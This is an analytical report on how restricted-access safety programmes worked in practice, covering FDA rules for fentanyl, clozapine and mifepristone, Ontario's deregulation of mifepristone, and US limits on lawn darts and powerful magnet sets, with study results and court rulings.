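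Alosetron (Lotronex), a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, had already been withdrawn and brought back. The FDA approved it in February 2000, and the manufacturer withdrew it that November after reports of severe constipation and of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel gets too little blood. Some patients died, but others campaigned for the drug's return, and in June 2002 the FDA allowed it again for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved. Doctors had to declare themselves qualified, sign an agreement with each patient and put a sticker on every prescription, which pharmacists had to take on trust, as they did with isotretinoin's yellow stickers.

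### Fentanyl: enrolment and a signature

Fast-acting fentanyl, officially called transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF), is absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved it only for cancer patients who already took opioids around the clock and still had sudden bursts of pain. The drug could fatally slow breathing in anyone who was not opioid-tolerant. Patients counted as tolerant after taking at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or more.

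From March 2012, one programme covered all these products. Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, describe how it worked for patients outside hospital:

1. The doctor read the training material, passed a knowledge test and signed an enrolment form, and had to do so again every two years.
2. The pharmacy enrolled, trained its staff and linked its computer system to the programme's.
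3. The first prescription enrolled the patient automatically. Doctor and patient then had ten working days to send in a signed agreement, and the pharmacy could fill at most three prescriptions in the meantime.
4. The computer system confirmed that the doctor, the pharmacy and the patient were all enrolled.

None of these steps checked whether the patient was taking other opioids. The programme relied instead on the agreement, in which the doctor originally declared, "My patient is opioid tolerant." The manufacturers and some doctors complained that this requirement restricted clinical judgement. The FDA then replaced the sentence with one that began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are those" and listed the doses, so a doctor could sign truthfully without declaring that the patient was opioid tolerant.

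### How often doctors broke the rule

Much of the evidence comes from *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (JAMA, 2019), by Rollman, Heyward and colleagues. They used a freedom of information request to obtain 4,877 pages of FDA documents, 1,065 of them only after appealing against redactions. The documents included six reports by the manufacturers on how the programme was doing, and the FDA's replies.

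The manufacturers' report of December 2015 used insurance claims to check whether patients had filled another opioid prescription just before receiving fentanyl. By that measure, 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, were not opioid-tolerant. A year later, the manufacturers reported shares for individual products ranging from 34.6% to 55.4%. (Sarpatwari and colleagues' 2023 paper mistakenly gives this range as the share who were tolerant.) The inspector general's 2020 review, *FDA’s Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, puts the 2015 figure at 42%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Claims also omit opioids that patients paid for themselves or received in hospital, so some of these patients were probably tolerant, but a great many prescriptions would have to be missing to bring the share down to an acceptable level.

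In the manufacturers' first annual survey, 87.4% of prescribers correctly answered that patients without opioid tolerance must not take fast-acting fentanyl, above the 65% that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed would count as adequate understanding. The surveys are weak evidence, because only about 6% of the doctors contacted over the years had answered by the time each round closed. Even among those who did answer, 34% said in the fourth annual survey that they prescribed the drug for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Prescribing for an unapproved use is legal, but this use contradicted the programme's training. Doctors mostly said they did so because the drug worked well, because it worked fast or because others had failed.

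Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, report more favourable results for the programme. They analysed 99,601 fentanyl prescriptions covered between 2010 and 2014 by Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people. They compared trends before and after the programme's launch in March 2012, using prescriptions for all opioids as a control. Before the launch, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by roughly six percentage points at the launch and kept falling.

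The two studies are compatible because they defined tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues counted a patient as tolerant if the average dose was high enough in any of several periods of up to 90 days, whereas the manufacturers required a suitable prescription covering the preceding seven days. The looser definition gives a lower share of non-tolerant patients. The programme may well have helped while still leaving many patients in danger.

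Total fentanyl prescribing fell by about 27% when the programme launched, while opioid prescribing in general did not change. The fall was almost identical for patients without a cancer diagnosis (27.0%) and patients with one (26.9%). The forms and training apparently put doctors off equally whether or not the drug was meant for the patient. About a year later prescribing began to climb again and returned almost to its old level, although fewer doctors were prescribing the drug. The recovery coincided with a surge in sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose manufacturer reportedly used aggressive and possibly illegal sales methods and helped doctors and patients through the programme's paperwork.

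### Five years of requests for better data

The manufacturers were responsible for finding and punishing violations of a programme that limited their own sales. Their plan listed prescribing to a non-tolerant patient as a violation and allowed them to warn, suspend or remove the doctor. Through the fifth annual report, they recorded no such violation and removed nobody for inappropriate prescribing, even though the fourth and fifth reports contained the insurance figures.

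The FDA answered each report by asking for something more, as the correspondence that Rollman and colleagues obtained shows.

| Manufacturers' report | Findings | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 39% of surveyed prescribers use the drug for chronic non-cancer pain | August 2014: track doctors who prescribe to non-tolerant patients |
| December 2014 | No improper prescribing detected | August 2015: analyse insurance claims |
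| December 2015 | 51% of patients not tolerant | November 2016: repeat the analysis for each product, in more detail |
| December 2016 | 35% to 55% not tolerant, depending on the product | December 2017: validate the method; the programme is not meeting its overall goal |

Each response took seven to eleven months, against an FDA target of six. By the time the manufacturers knew what the agency wanted, the next report was nearly due. The inspector general attributes the slow pace partly to the agency's insistence on scientifically robust data. The uncertainties in the claims gave that caution some basis, but the FDA could have required proof of tolerance while it waited for a more exact figure. Its own analysis had also found that abuse of these drugs, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had increased since the programme began. Up to 57% of the 291 deaths associated with the drugs in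 the 2015 report may have involved unapproved uses.

In August 2018 the FDA presented the evidence to its outside advisers, and in March 2019 it announced stricter rules. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, spoke of a possible "disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescribing behavior" (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*). The agency approved the final rules in December 2020, and they took effect on March 29, 2021, more than five years after the manufacturers had first reported the 51%.

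### Stricter rules and the end of production

Under the new rules, doctors had to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and the pharmacy had to verify it before dispensing the drug. Hospital pharmacies needed their own procedures for checking tolerance. A registry of all patients receiving the drug outside hospital would record overdoses, addiction and accidental exposure. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers* (2024), a pharmacist could confirm tolerance from the state's prescription database, the pharmacy's own records or a call to the doctor. Much of this information already existed when the old programme checked only enrolment.

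The inspector general noticed that the revised goals no longer limited the drug to "appropriate patients", and worried that doctors might take this as permission to prescribe it for other kinds of pain. At the 2018 meeting the FDA had said that the programme was meant to ensure that patients were already opioid-tolerant, not necessarily to prevent unapproved uses.

All doctors and pharmacies outside hospitals had to train and certify again. Some had trouble doing so, which left some patients unable to fill their prescriptions, according to FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021*. The number of patients had already been falling. Pain News Network's *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued* puts enrolment at over 4,700 in 2017 and fewer than 150 in 2024. Rollman and colleagues give 42,164 for the end of 2016, which probably includes everyone who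 had ever enrolled. Reports of harm fell by about 80%, but far fewer people were taking the drugs.

The manufacturers stopped all production on September 30, 2024. The FDA said it had not asked them to. One of the remaining patients blamed the paperwork, saying it made doctors avoid the drugs "like the plague". Price mattered too, since a supply for a few days or weeks could cost thousands of dollars and insurers often refused to pay. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills attributes the decision to falling sales and also points to lawsuits over how companies had marketed opioids. Cancer patients who depended on the drugs and had followed every rule lost access too.

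### Evidence from other programmes

The FDA also struggled to evaluate programmes other than the fentanyl one. The inspector general's 2013 audit found that seven of 49 programmes were meeting all their goals and that half of the manufacturers' assessments were incomplete. The FDA missed its own deadline, then 60 days, for reviewing almost all of the assessments. The auditors made seven recommendations, and the FDA accepted six. Three were still open in 2020, including one that the FDA seek the legal power to enforce its assessment plans.

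When the FDA lacked usable data, it sometimes changed a programme's goal. The programme for long-acting opioids was originally meant to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths. In 2018, after years in which it could not tell whether the programme did so, the agency redefined success as training prescribers. The training was voluntary, and only 28% of prescribers had taken it between 2012 and 2016, according to a study cited by Sarpatwari and colleagues in their 2023 paper. They also cite studies of other programmes. Unapproved use of eltrombopag, a drug that raises blood platelet counts, fell while a programme covered it, but a programme for two anaemia drugs had no effect on how often doctors started patients on them without good evidence.

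Sarpatwari and colleagues also asked doctors and patients what it was like to use such programmes. They ranked the 40 programmes with ETASU in place in January 2016 by strictness and picked four from the stricter half. Besides natalizumab, these covered riociguat, which treats high blood pressure in the lungs but can cause birth defects; sodium oxybate, which treats narcolepsy but can suppress breathing; and vigabatrin, which treats epilepsy but can damage eyesight. In 2016 and 2017 they interviewed 31 doctors and 63 patients and caregivers for about an hour each.

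Most of the doctors knew the rules and thought they made little difference, because they would have tested and counselled their patients anyway. Some were more willing to prescribe because the extra oversight reassured them. Opinions on the paperwork varied, even for the same drug. One natalizumab prescriber said the forms took 60 seconds, while another called the programme superfluous. Several doctors thought the programmes helped colleagues who rarely treated the disease, but others said those colleagues referred their patients to a specialist. Of the 31 doctors, 28 worked at academic medical centres, so the study includes few of those who might have needed the rules most.

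An earlier survey at Kaiser Permanente, covering 21 drugs, was somewhat more positive. Most cancer specialists and primary care doctors there said the programmes had a moderate or substantial effect on their dealings with patients.

Of the 63 patients and caregivers, 54 said the programme had no influence on their decision to take the drug or made them more comfortable with it. But 34 had trouble getting the drug for reasons other than insurance, such as long journeys to an infusion centre or monthly visits for a pregnancy test. Fifteen found the requirements excessive ("I'm all for safety. I'm just not for overkill," said one). Twenty believed the programme existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor, for example by protecting them from lawsuits.

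Sarpatwari and colleagues recruited only people who had taken the drug within the previous two years or cared for someone who had, so the interviews leave out patients who didn't finish the enrolment form or whose doctor never signed up.

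## Clozapine and mifepristone: what happened when restrictions were lifted

Ending a restriction can show how many people it kept from a drug and whether it protected those who took it. The FDA ended the programme for the antipsychotic clozapine in 2025, and Canada ended its special rules for the abortion drug mifepristone in 2017.

### Clozapine's risk and the dispensing lock

Clozapine is the most effective drug for schizophrenia that has resisted at least two other antipsychotics, and the only one the FDA has approved for it. Between 20 and 30% of people with schizophrenia have this form. In rare cases clozapine causes severe neutropenia (agranulocytosis), in which the blood loses nearly all its neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria. An ordinary infection can then be fatal. In 1975, six months after the drug's launch in Finland, 17 patients developed the condition and eight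 of them died, according to *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026). Several countries withdrew clozapine, and the FDA did not approve it until 1989.

A blood test can reveal the loss of neutrophils before an infection takes hold, which gives the doctor time to stop the drug. US patients therefore had to have regular tests from the start, at first through a registry run by the manufacturer. In 2015 the FDA put all manufacturers under a single REMS, which worked like this:

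1. The prescriber read the training material, passed a knowledge test and obtained a certificate. The pharmacy needed one too, and the patient had to enrol.
2. The patient had a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that for as long as treatment lasted.
3. The prescriber entered each neutrophil count in a central database.
4. The pharmacist checked the database before dispensing and withheld the drug if there was no up-to-date count.

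Tests became less frequent the longer a patient took clozapine, but the risk falls much faster. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Palmer, McClanahan and Rodriguez-Porcel, 2025) cites a 2018 meta-analysis in which about 0.9% of patients developed severe neutropenia, and a national study from Finland in which the risk was highest in the first month and minimal after a year. A patient who took clozapine for ten years would have had about 147 tests, 108 of them after the first year. In another study it cites, patients past the first year did no worse with tests every three months than with monthly tests. The European Medicines Agency now permits annual tests after two years without neutropenia.

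### The arguments for and against the lock

Critics of the programme objected mainly that pharmacists had to withhold the drug when a count was late or missing, even if the patient had taken it safely for years. Patients who stop clozapine after doing well on it risk relapse and a return to hospital. Frequent data entry also deterred doctors from prescribing it. De las Cuevas (2025), in *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, adds that neutropenia accounts for only 2.3% of the deaths in US reports on clozapine to the World Health Organization's database, far fewer than pneumonia and other infections. But American patients had to be tested for most of the period those reports cover, so the figure may be low because the programme worked.

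Americans use clozapine much less than its effectiveness would suggest. Generally, fewer than 10% of Americans with schizophrenia take it, compared with up to 20% in Finland. Between 2015 and 2020, Medicare prescriptions fell by 18%, adjusted for population. The REMS may have contributed, but prescribing varied up to nine-fold between states with the same rules, so much of the underuse must have other causes.

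The best evidence for the programme comes from the doctors who used it. For *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (2025), Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 750 physicians who had prescribed clozapine in 2021 or 2022. Of the 196 who responded, 64% agreed that the positives of certification outweighed the negatives, and 68% said the same of the blood-testing requirement. More than three-quarters considered the tests clinically necessary. Yet 71% called the requirement burdensome for patients, and 60% said it often delayed treatment.

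The survey took place between May 2022 and January 2023 and left out doctors who had stopped prescribing clozapine or never started. Several of its authors worked at the FDA. Doctors who had graduated less than 15 years earlier were the most critical. Of these, 43% held a negative view of some part of the programme, compared with 19% of those who had graduated at least 35 years earlier. Sarpatwari and colleagues suggest that older doctors may be less comfortable with the drug and grateful for the safeguards. In many other countries only psychiatrists may prescribe clozapine, but in the United States any doctor can, which strengthens the case for some kind of check.

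### How the programme ended

The clozapine programme's reputation suffered when it changed software, as iPLEDGE's did a month later. On November 15, 2021, the clozapine programme moved to a new vendor, and every prescriber and pharmacy had to certify again. Callers waited so long for help that the FDA told pharmacists it would not object if they dispensed clozapine without authorization. In September 2023, the agency announced a full re-evaluation of the programme.

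Two FDA advisory committees met jointly in November 2024 and voted 14 to 1 to end the requirements. According to De las Cuevas, they concluded that the programme obstructed care without making patients significantly safer. They also heard from patients and families about delays that had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts. On February 24, 2025, the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part, and the programme formally ended on June 13.

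The FDA still recommends the same schedule of blood tests for patients on clozapine, and the label still warns of severe neutropenia, but pharmacists no longer need to see a test result before they dispense the drug.

### Prescribing after the programme

Preusch and colleagues were the first to measure what happened next. They used TriNetX, a network of electronic health records, to study 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder at 62 US healthcare organizations. For each month from January 2024 to April 2026, they calculated the share of patients with no previous clozapine prescription who received their first. They then ran an interrupted time series analysis with March 2025 as the point of change. This method fits a line to the months before a change and tests whether the later months jump away from it or follow a different slope.

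New prescriptions averaged 9.86 per 10,000 patients a month before the change and 14.99 afterwards, an increase of about half. The slope, which had been almost flat, rose by 0.76 per month (P = .002), and the rate reached 26.45 in April 2026. There was no immediate jump (estimate −0.52, 95% confidence interval −3.87 to 2.83). Setting the change at June 2025 gave a similar result.

However, the number of new prescriptions fell, from an average of 154 a month to 140. The rate rose because the number of patients in the denominator fell by about a third, from roughly 157,000 to 103,000, with most of the decline after late 2025. If the missing patients were as likely to start clozapine as those who remained, the higher rate reflects a real change in prescribing. If they were mostly people who rarely see a psychiatrist, the rate would have risen even if doctors had prescribed as before.

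The figures for all clozapine patients suggest that the mix of patients changed. Their share rose from 6% to 7%, an increase equal to roughly 1,400 patients in the smaller population. At the old rate, that population would have had about 100 new prescriptions a month instead of 140. The difference is fewer than 600 prescriptions over 14 months, too few to explain the increase. Some patients may have stayed on the drug longer, but people on clozapine also visit clinics often for blood tests, which makes them less likely to drop out of the monthly records.

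The study had no comparison group, such as prescriptions for another antipsychotic in the same hospitals. Its records also did not cover state psychiatric hospitals, where many patients start clozapine. Among patients under 25, prescribing was already rising before the change. Preusch and colleagues therefore report only an association between the end of the REMS and the increase. They also cite a survey of 155 psychiatric nurses with prescribing rights, of whom only 20.5% said they were likely to prescribe clozapine now that the programme was gone.

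The study measured only prescribing, not neutropenia, infections, deaths or whether patients still had their blood tests. Even if it had counted deaths, it would have been too small to reveal much about them. About 2,000 patients started clozapine in the 14 months after the change, and at a risk of 0.9% about 18 of them would develop severe neutropenia. If doctors caught most of those cases in time, very few patients would die with or without the restrictions.

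### Mifepristone in Canada

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, ends an early pregnancy. When it went on sale in Canada in January 2017, the rules resembled those in the United States. According to *Trends in Abortion Rates in Ontario, Canada*, prescribers had to complete training, obtain a signed consent form, hand over the drug themselves and watch the patient take it. The regulator, Health Canada, gradually removed these conditions. Since November 7, 2017, any doctor or nurse practitioner has been able to prescribe mifepristone, and any pharmacist can dispense it for the patient to take at home.

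Researchers in Ontario, home to nearly 40% of Canadians, used the province's health insurance records to track mifepristone's use and safety. The records covered 314,859 abortions between January 2012 and March 2020, and almost all hospital visits in the six weeks after each one.

| | Before mifepristone (2012–2016) | With restrictions (January–November 2017) | Without restrictions (November 2017–March 2020) |
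|---|---|---|---|
| Abortions | 195,183 | 35,644 | 84,032 |
| Share using medication | 2.2% | 8.3% | 31.4% |
| Severe adverse events | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Complications | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.69% |
| Later procedure to empty the uterus | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Pregnancy continued to delivery | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

Severe adverse events included blood transfusions, abdominal surgery, intensive care and sepsis. After adjustment for earlier trends, these events were 0.01 percentage points more common in the unrestricted period than before mifepristone (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), and complications were 0.06 points more common (−0.07 to 0.18). Neither difference was statistically significant. Later procedures and continuing pregnancies did increase, which the researchers expected when more patients chose medication abortion, because it fails more often than surgery.

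The study mainly compares the first and last columns of the table, before mifepristone arrived and after the restrictions ended, though it is often taken as a test of the restrictions. The researchers left the restricted period out of their formal analysis because it lasted only ten months and the rules kept changing. The results show that a province can introduce mifepristone as an ordinary prescription drug without a detectable rise in complications. The study did not measure how many complications the restrictions would have prevented, though the similar figures for 2017 suggest few.

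The severe events were also so rare that the study could have missed a large relative change. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.4 to 3.4, so the risk may have tripled. Even then it would have been only about one in 1,000. A British study of 52,142 patients, which the Ontario researchers cite, made a more direct comparison. Success rates and serious adverse events were similar under restrictions like the American ones and under a system that allowed remote consultations and used ultrasound only when there was a reason.

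Use of the drug grew much faster in Ontario than in the United States, where medication accounted for 5.2% of abortions two years after approval and took 17 years to reach 39%. The rules probably explain part of this gap, but Ontario also made the drug free in August 2017. Ontario's overall abortion rate continued to fall, from 11.9 per 1,000 women a year to 11.3, but the final rate was 1.2 per 1,000 higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. People would see those additional abortions as a benefit of easier access or as a harm, depending on their view of abortion rights.

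### The US rules and the dispute over them

The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 and has loosened the conditions on its use several times. Until 2016, only physicians could prescribe it, patients had to make three office visits, and prescribers had to report every serious adverse event. Since then, prescribers have had to report only deaths, so the FDA receives less information about nonfatal events. In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a court suspended the rule that patients must collect the drug in person. The FDA itself suspended the rule in April 2021. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which supports access to abortion, says in its *Statement for the Record* that the agency cited four studies and the absence of new safety concerns during the six months of the court order.

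In 2023 the FDA permanently dropped the in-person rule but kept three conditions: prescribers must be certified, pharmacies must be certified, and each patient must sign an agreement form. The form had no measurable effect on knowledge in the randomized trial described earlier. Certified pharmacies must also confirm that the prescriber is certified and be able to deliver the drug within four days, according to the Hawaii federal court's *Order on Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Drug Topics' *Removal of REMS Contributes to Access of Mifepristone* (2026) reports that monthly pharmacy sales rose from about 18 to more than 2,730, with mail-order pharmacies accounting for about 98% of the later sales. These figures show how patients now obtain the drug but not how many more take it, because clinics previously handed it out directly.

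Both sides have challenged the 2023 decision in court. Abortion providers and several states argue that the remaining conditions burden patients and have no scientific basis. Other states argue that the FDA had too little evidence to drop the in-person rule. Louisiana adds that pills sent by post undermine its abortion ban, and a resident of the state who joined the suit says that a former partner ordered the drug in her name and coerced her into taking it. UCLA Law's *The Mifepristone Litigation and Federal Action Tracker*, which favours access, lists the main rulings:

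| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Federal court, Washington state | The FDA's decision to keep the conditions was reasonable |
| October 2025 | Federal court, Hawaii | The FDA did not justify the conditions and must reassess them |
| April 2026 | Federal court, Louisiana | The challenge to the end of the in-person rule will probably succeed, but the case must wait for the FDA's own review |
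| May 1, 2026 | Fifth Circuit appeals court | The in-person rule applies again |
| May 14, 2026 | Supreme Court | The Fifth Circuit's order has no effect during the appeal |
| July 2026 | Federal court, Virginia | The FDA did not justify the 2023 rules and must reconsider them |

Duncan (2026) opens the Fifth Circuit's opinion by noting that President Biden had ordered agencies to expand access to medication abortion a year before the 2023 change. In the Virginia case, *Whole Woman's Health Alliance v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Ballou (2026) declared the 2023 rules unlawful as "arbitrary and capricious". *US judge blocks Biden-era restrictions on prescribing abortion drug* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that the judge struck down the certification rule, but UCLA Law records only an order to reconsider.

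The FDA had meanwhile begun a new review. In September 2025 it gave as reasons inadequate consideration in its earlier decisions and "recent studies raising concerns about the safety of mifepristone as currently administered", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). UCLA Law counters that a single report prompted the review and that more than 260 researchers have called that report unreliable. The FDA expected to finish its safety study by mid-December 2026, report by March 2027, and then decide whether to change the rules (Perrone, 2026, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue*).

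### Removing the gate and keeping the precaution

Under the clozapine programme, pharmacists refused to dispense the drug without a blood test result. The FDA could remove that restriction and keep the testing as a precaution because doctors can order the test without a database. Loosening the safeguard, in the sense used so far, would have meant telling doctors that patients needed fewer tests, which the FDA did not do.

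Blood monitoring can burden patients even after the REMS has ended. Palmer and colleagues, who treat movement disorders, cite a Parkinson's clinic where frequent blood draws were the main reason patients stopped taking clozapine, particularly when they moved into nursing homes. Such patients gain little from the end of the REMS if their doctors still follow the recommended testing schedule. This may be one reason clozapine prescribing rose slowly, if it rose at all.

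Doctors can now also depart from the testing schedule. Palmer and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to skip the tests altogether for some people with advanced Parkinson's disease, because the risk of neutropenia is low and untreated psychosis is so distressing. Some departures will be sensible and others careless, and the FDA no longer has a database that could show how common either kind is. Even under the restrictions, only 61% of the surveyed doctors said that their patients always or almost always kept to the schedule. Some pharmacies and insurers, however, kept demanding blood results after the FDA stopped requiring them.

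It is harder to say which precaution the in-person rule for mifepristone enforced. At a visit, a clinician can do an ultrasound scan to date the pregnancy and check whether it is ectopic (growing outside the womb). But the rule concerned where patients received the drug, and did not itself require a scan. In Ontario, clinicians now decide whether a patient needs one. The share of abortions after which doctors discovered an ectopic pregnancy rose from 0.15% before mifepristone to 0.22% without restrictions, but it had already been rising, and the adjusted difference was close to zero (−0.03 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.09).

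## Magnets, lawn darts, pesticides and cold medicine: limits on sale

A pharmacist who dispensed clozapine could check the patient's blood count first, but a shop that sells garden games, farm chemicals or cold tablets rarely knows who will use the product or why. The shop can ask for proof of age or identity, display a warning and cap the amount sold. Governments have tried such limits on several everyday products and replaced some of the limits with bans, so the two can be compared.

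### Lawn darts: an adult game in family homes

A lawn dart is about a foot long and weighs up to half a pound. Players throw it underhand so that it lands point first in a plastic ring on the grass. In November 1970 the FDA, which then regulated toys, proposed to ban the darts after reports of injured children. A month later it limited their sale instead. A manufacturer challenged the limits in court, and *R. B. Jarts, Inc., Petitioner, v. Elliot L. Richardson* (Friendly, 1971) describes them. Companies could sell the darts only as a game of skill for adults, with warnings on the box and in the instructions, and never in toy shops or toy departments.

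The manufacturer lost. Friendly did not decide whether the government could ban darts sold under these conditions, but noted that a later court could draw on experience with the rule. The case had already shown the rule's main weakness, which was that a child who had enjoyed the game with adults might try more dangerous versions when no adult was around.

For the next 17 years nobody measured how well the rule worked. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over toy safety from the FDA in 1973, at first knew of only about two dozen injuries, according to Mental Floss' *How One Grieving Father Got Lawn Darts Banned*. In April 1987 a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California, and her father, David, pressed the agency to check its figures. The agency then counted lawn darts separately from other darts for the first time and estimated that they had caused 6,100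 emergency-room visits between 1978 and 1986. About four in five of the injured were under 15. Over roughly a decade, 150 to 200 darts pierced someone's skull, according to Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Commission Moves to Ban Lawn Darts by End of Year*.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission also checked whether companies were following the rule. Its public warning, *LAWN DARTS CAN CAUSE SERIOUS OR FATAL HEAD INJURIES AND DEATH*, mentions "numerous violations" of the labelling and retail requirements. Mental Floss reports that inspectors collected 21 sets from 14 manufacturers and found that most broke the labelling rules, and that a third of the 53 retailers surveyed displayed the darts in toy departments or alongside children's equipment.

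Full compliance might not have saved Michelle Snow, however. *Daughter Killed by Lawn Dart* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that her father did not know he owned any darts. He had bought a volleyball set that came in a box with other games, and the box had a tiny warning label. Another child found the darts in the garage. The agency's chairman, Terrence Scanlon, said that her death had involved no violation of the rules. The official findings behind the later ban, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2016) still publishes with its regulations, also suggest that compliance might not have been enough. Children were using the darts in all 25 injury reports that identified the user.

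The agency first tried to make the limits work. In October 1987 it postponed a decision on a ban to see whether manufacturers would follow voluntary labelling standards. In March 1988 it voted 2 to 1 for better labels and tougher enforcement instead of a ban. It then sued Sears, the country's largest retailer, which agreed to stop selling lawn darts in about 500 stores (*CPSC SUES SEARS TO HALT IMPROPER SALE OF LAWN DARTS*).

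In May the agency changed course and voted to ban lawn darts. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Votes Lawn Dart Ban* (1988) includes the commissioners' conflicting statements. Carol Dawson, who voted against the ban, called it the most extreme sanction available and said that the agency had not thoroughly tried the alternatives. She had a point, since many shops had ignored the existing rule and there was little evidence of what an enforced rule would achieve. Anne Graham had pointed out in March that the agency's technical staff did not expect adult-only marketing to keep children from using the darts, even with the extra labelling. The injury reports support Graham, because a shop cannot control who uses the darts after they are sold.

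Congress also ordered the agency to revoke the exemption for adult games, and the ban took effect on December 19, 1988. Players lost little, because they had plenty of other garden games. But the agency did not recall the darts people already owned, and 1 to 1.5 million units had been sold each year. *Following Recent Injury CPSC Reissues Warning* (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1997) reports that a dart pierced the skull of a seven-year-old boy in Indiana more than eight years after the ban.

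### Magnets: a rule imposed, struck down and replaced

Small, powerful magnets became popular as desk toys around 2009. A typical set contains 216 balls, each 5 mm across, and costs less than $20. If a child swallows two or more, the magnets can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and cut off the blood supply to the tissue between them. That tissue may then die and perforate. The early symptoms resemble a stomach bug, so parents and doctors can easily miss the cause.

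US toy standards already barred loose magnets this strong from toys for children under 14 before the sets became popular. A magnet counts as hazardous if it fits inside a small cylinder used to test for swallowable parts and has a "flux index" of 50 or more. The flux index is the square of the magnet's surface field (in kilogauss) multiplied by its cross-sectional area (in square millimetres). The balls in a typical set have a flux index of 300 to 400. Sellers could still offer the sets by labelling them for ages 14 and over.

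Many children got hold of magnets despite the labels, often from relatives or friends, or by finding loose ones. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) reports that at least 66 of the swallowing incidents in one of the agency's databases between 2010 and 2021 involved products with both an age label and a warning about the internal injury. Only 14 reports mentioned a product that had neither. These counts don't show that warnings were useless, because most reports contained no information about labels and nobody knows how many incidents the labels prevented.

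In October 2014 the agency extended the toy limit to all magnet sets, regardless of the buyer's age, starting in April 2015. Zen Magnets, a manufacturer, sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule on November 22, 2016, because the agency had not adequately justified its injury estimates or weighed what the public would lose. The sets returned to the market, so the agency could compare injuries before, during and after the restriction.

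| Period | Status of powerful magnet sets | Estimated emergency visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | On sale, though under growing pressure from 2012 | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016 | Rule announced, then in force until late 2016 | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021 | On sale again | 2,400 |

The counts include visits involving magnets of unknown type but exclude those known to involve products such as kitchen magnets and children's toys. The annual average rose by about 85% after the court's decision, with visits jumping abruptly from 1,400 in 2016 to 2,900 in 2017. These estimates are imprecise because they come from a sample of hospitals. If the errors in the last two periods are independent, the increase in the annual average, estimated at 1,100 visits, could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,000.

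Poison-centre calls rose much more. *Magnet Injuries in Children* (Middelberg et al., 2021) found that calls about magnets fell by 33% after the sets left the market and increased by 444% after they returned. But publicity about the danger may prompt more parents and doctors to call, so the hospital figures are probably a better guide to the number of injuries, though both moved in the same direction.

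A fall followed by a rise is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because a steady trend in reporting or children's behaviour would not normally reverse when a court acts. However, *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*, a case report, cites estimates that peaked at over 3,000 in 2012 and fell by 13% a year until 2015, so most of this decline came before the 2014 rule took effect. The agency had already been pressing companies to stop selling the sets, and the maker of Buckyballs, the best-known brand, closed at the end of 2012. The data are therefore better evidence that fewer sets on sale meant fewer injuries than that the rule itself caused the fall.

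Hospital records also seldom name the product. About 20,000 of the estimated 26,600 visits between 2010 and 2021 involved unidentified magnets. The Consumer Product Safety Commission argues that many of these must have come from magnet sets, partly because visits fell while only magnet sets were restricted. That inference is reasonable if the restriction caused the fall, but the fall cannot then also be independent proof that the restriction worked. Children also swallowed magnets before the sets were common. *Magnet Ingestion in Children Management Guidelines and Prevention* cites an estimate of 16,386 possible cases between 2002 and 2011, so some injuries would continue even if every set disappeared.

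Injuries after the sets returned were often serious. A study of 596 patients at 25 children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019 found that 46% needed a procedure to remove the magnets or treat complications, and nearly 10% suffered harm such as a perforation or blockage. The study had no earlier period for comparison, so it does not show whether injuries had become more common.

In 2022 the agency issued a broader rule covering jewellery and other adult amusements as well as magnet sets. Members of the public had suggested checking identification, requiring an adult's signature or limiting sales to certain shops. The agency answered that the law lets it set performance and labelling standards but not restrict sales, and that children get magnets from many sources besides shops. Checks would also have been hard to enforce online. Of 69 internet sellers that a contractor found in 2018, only nine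 still sold magnet sets in 2020, and 29 new ones had appeared.

The new rule exempts magnets sold solely to educators, researchers and other professionals for their work. This is a form of gated access, but the rule sets no procedure for checking a buyer's profession, so the magnets could still reach the public.

The agency valued the injuries from identified products at $51.8 million a year and the loss to buyers and sellers at $10 million to $17.5 million, assuming annual sales of 500,000. To estimate the benefit, it assumed that the rule would prevent all these injuries, which is unlikely while older magnets remain in homes. Even at the highest cost, the rule would break even if it prevented about a third of them. Visits fell by more than that, about 43%, between the first two periods in the table.

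### Pesticides: bans and sales limits compared

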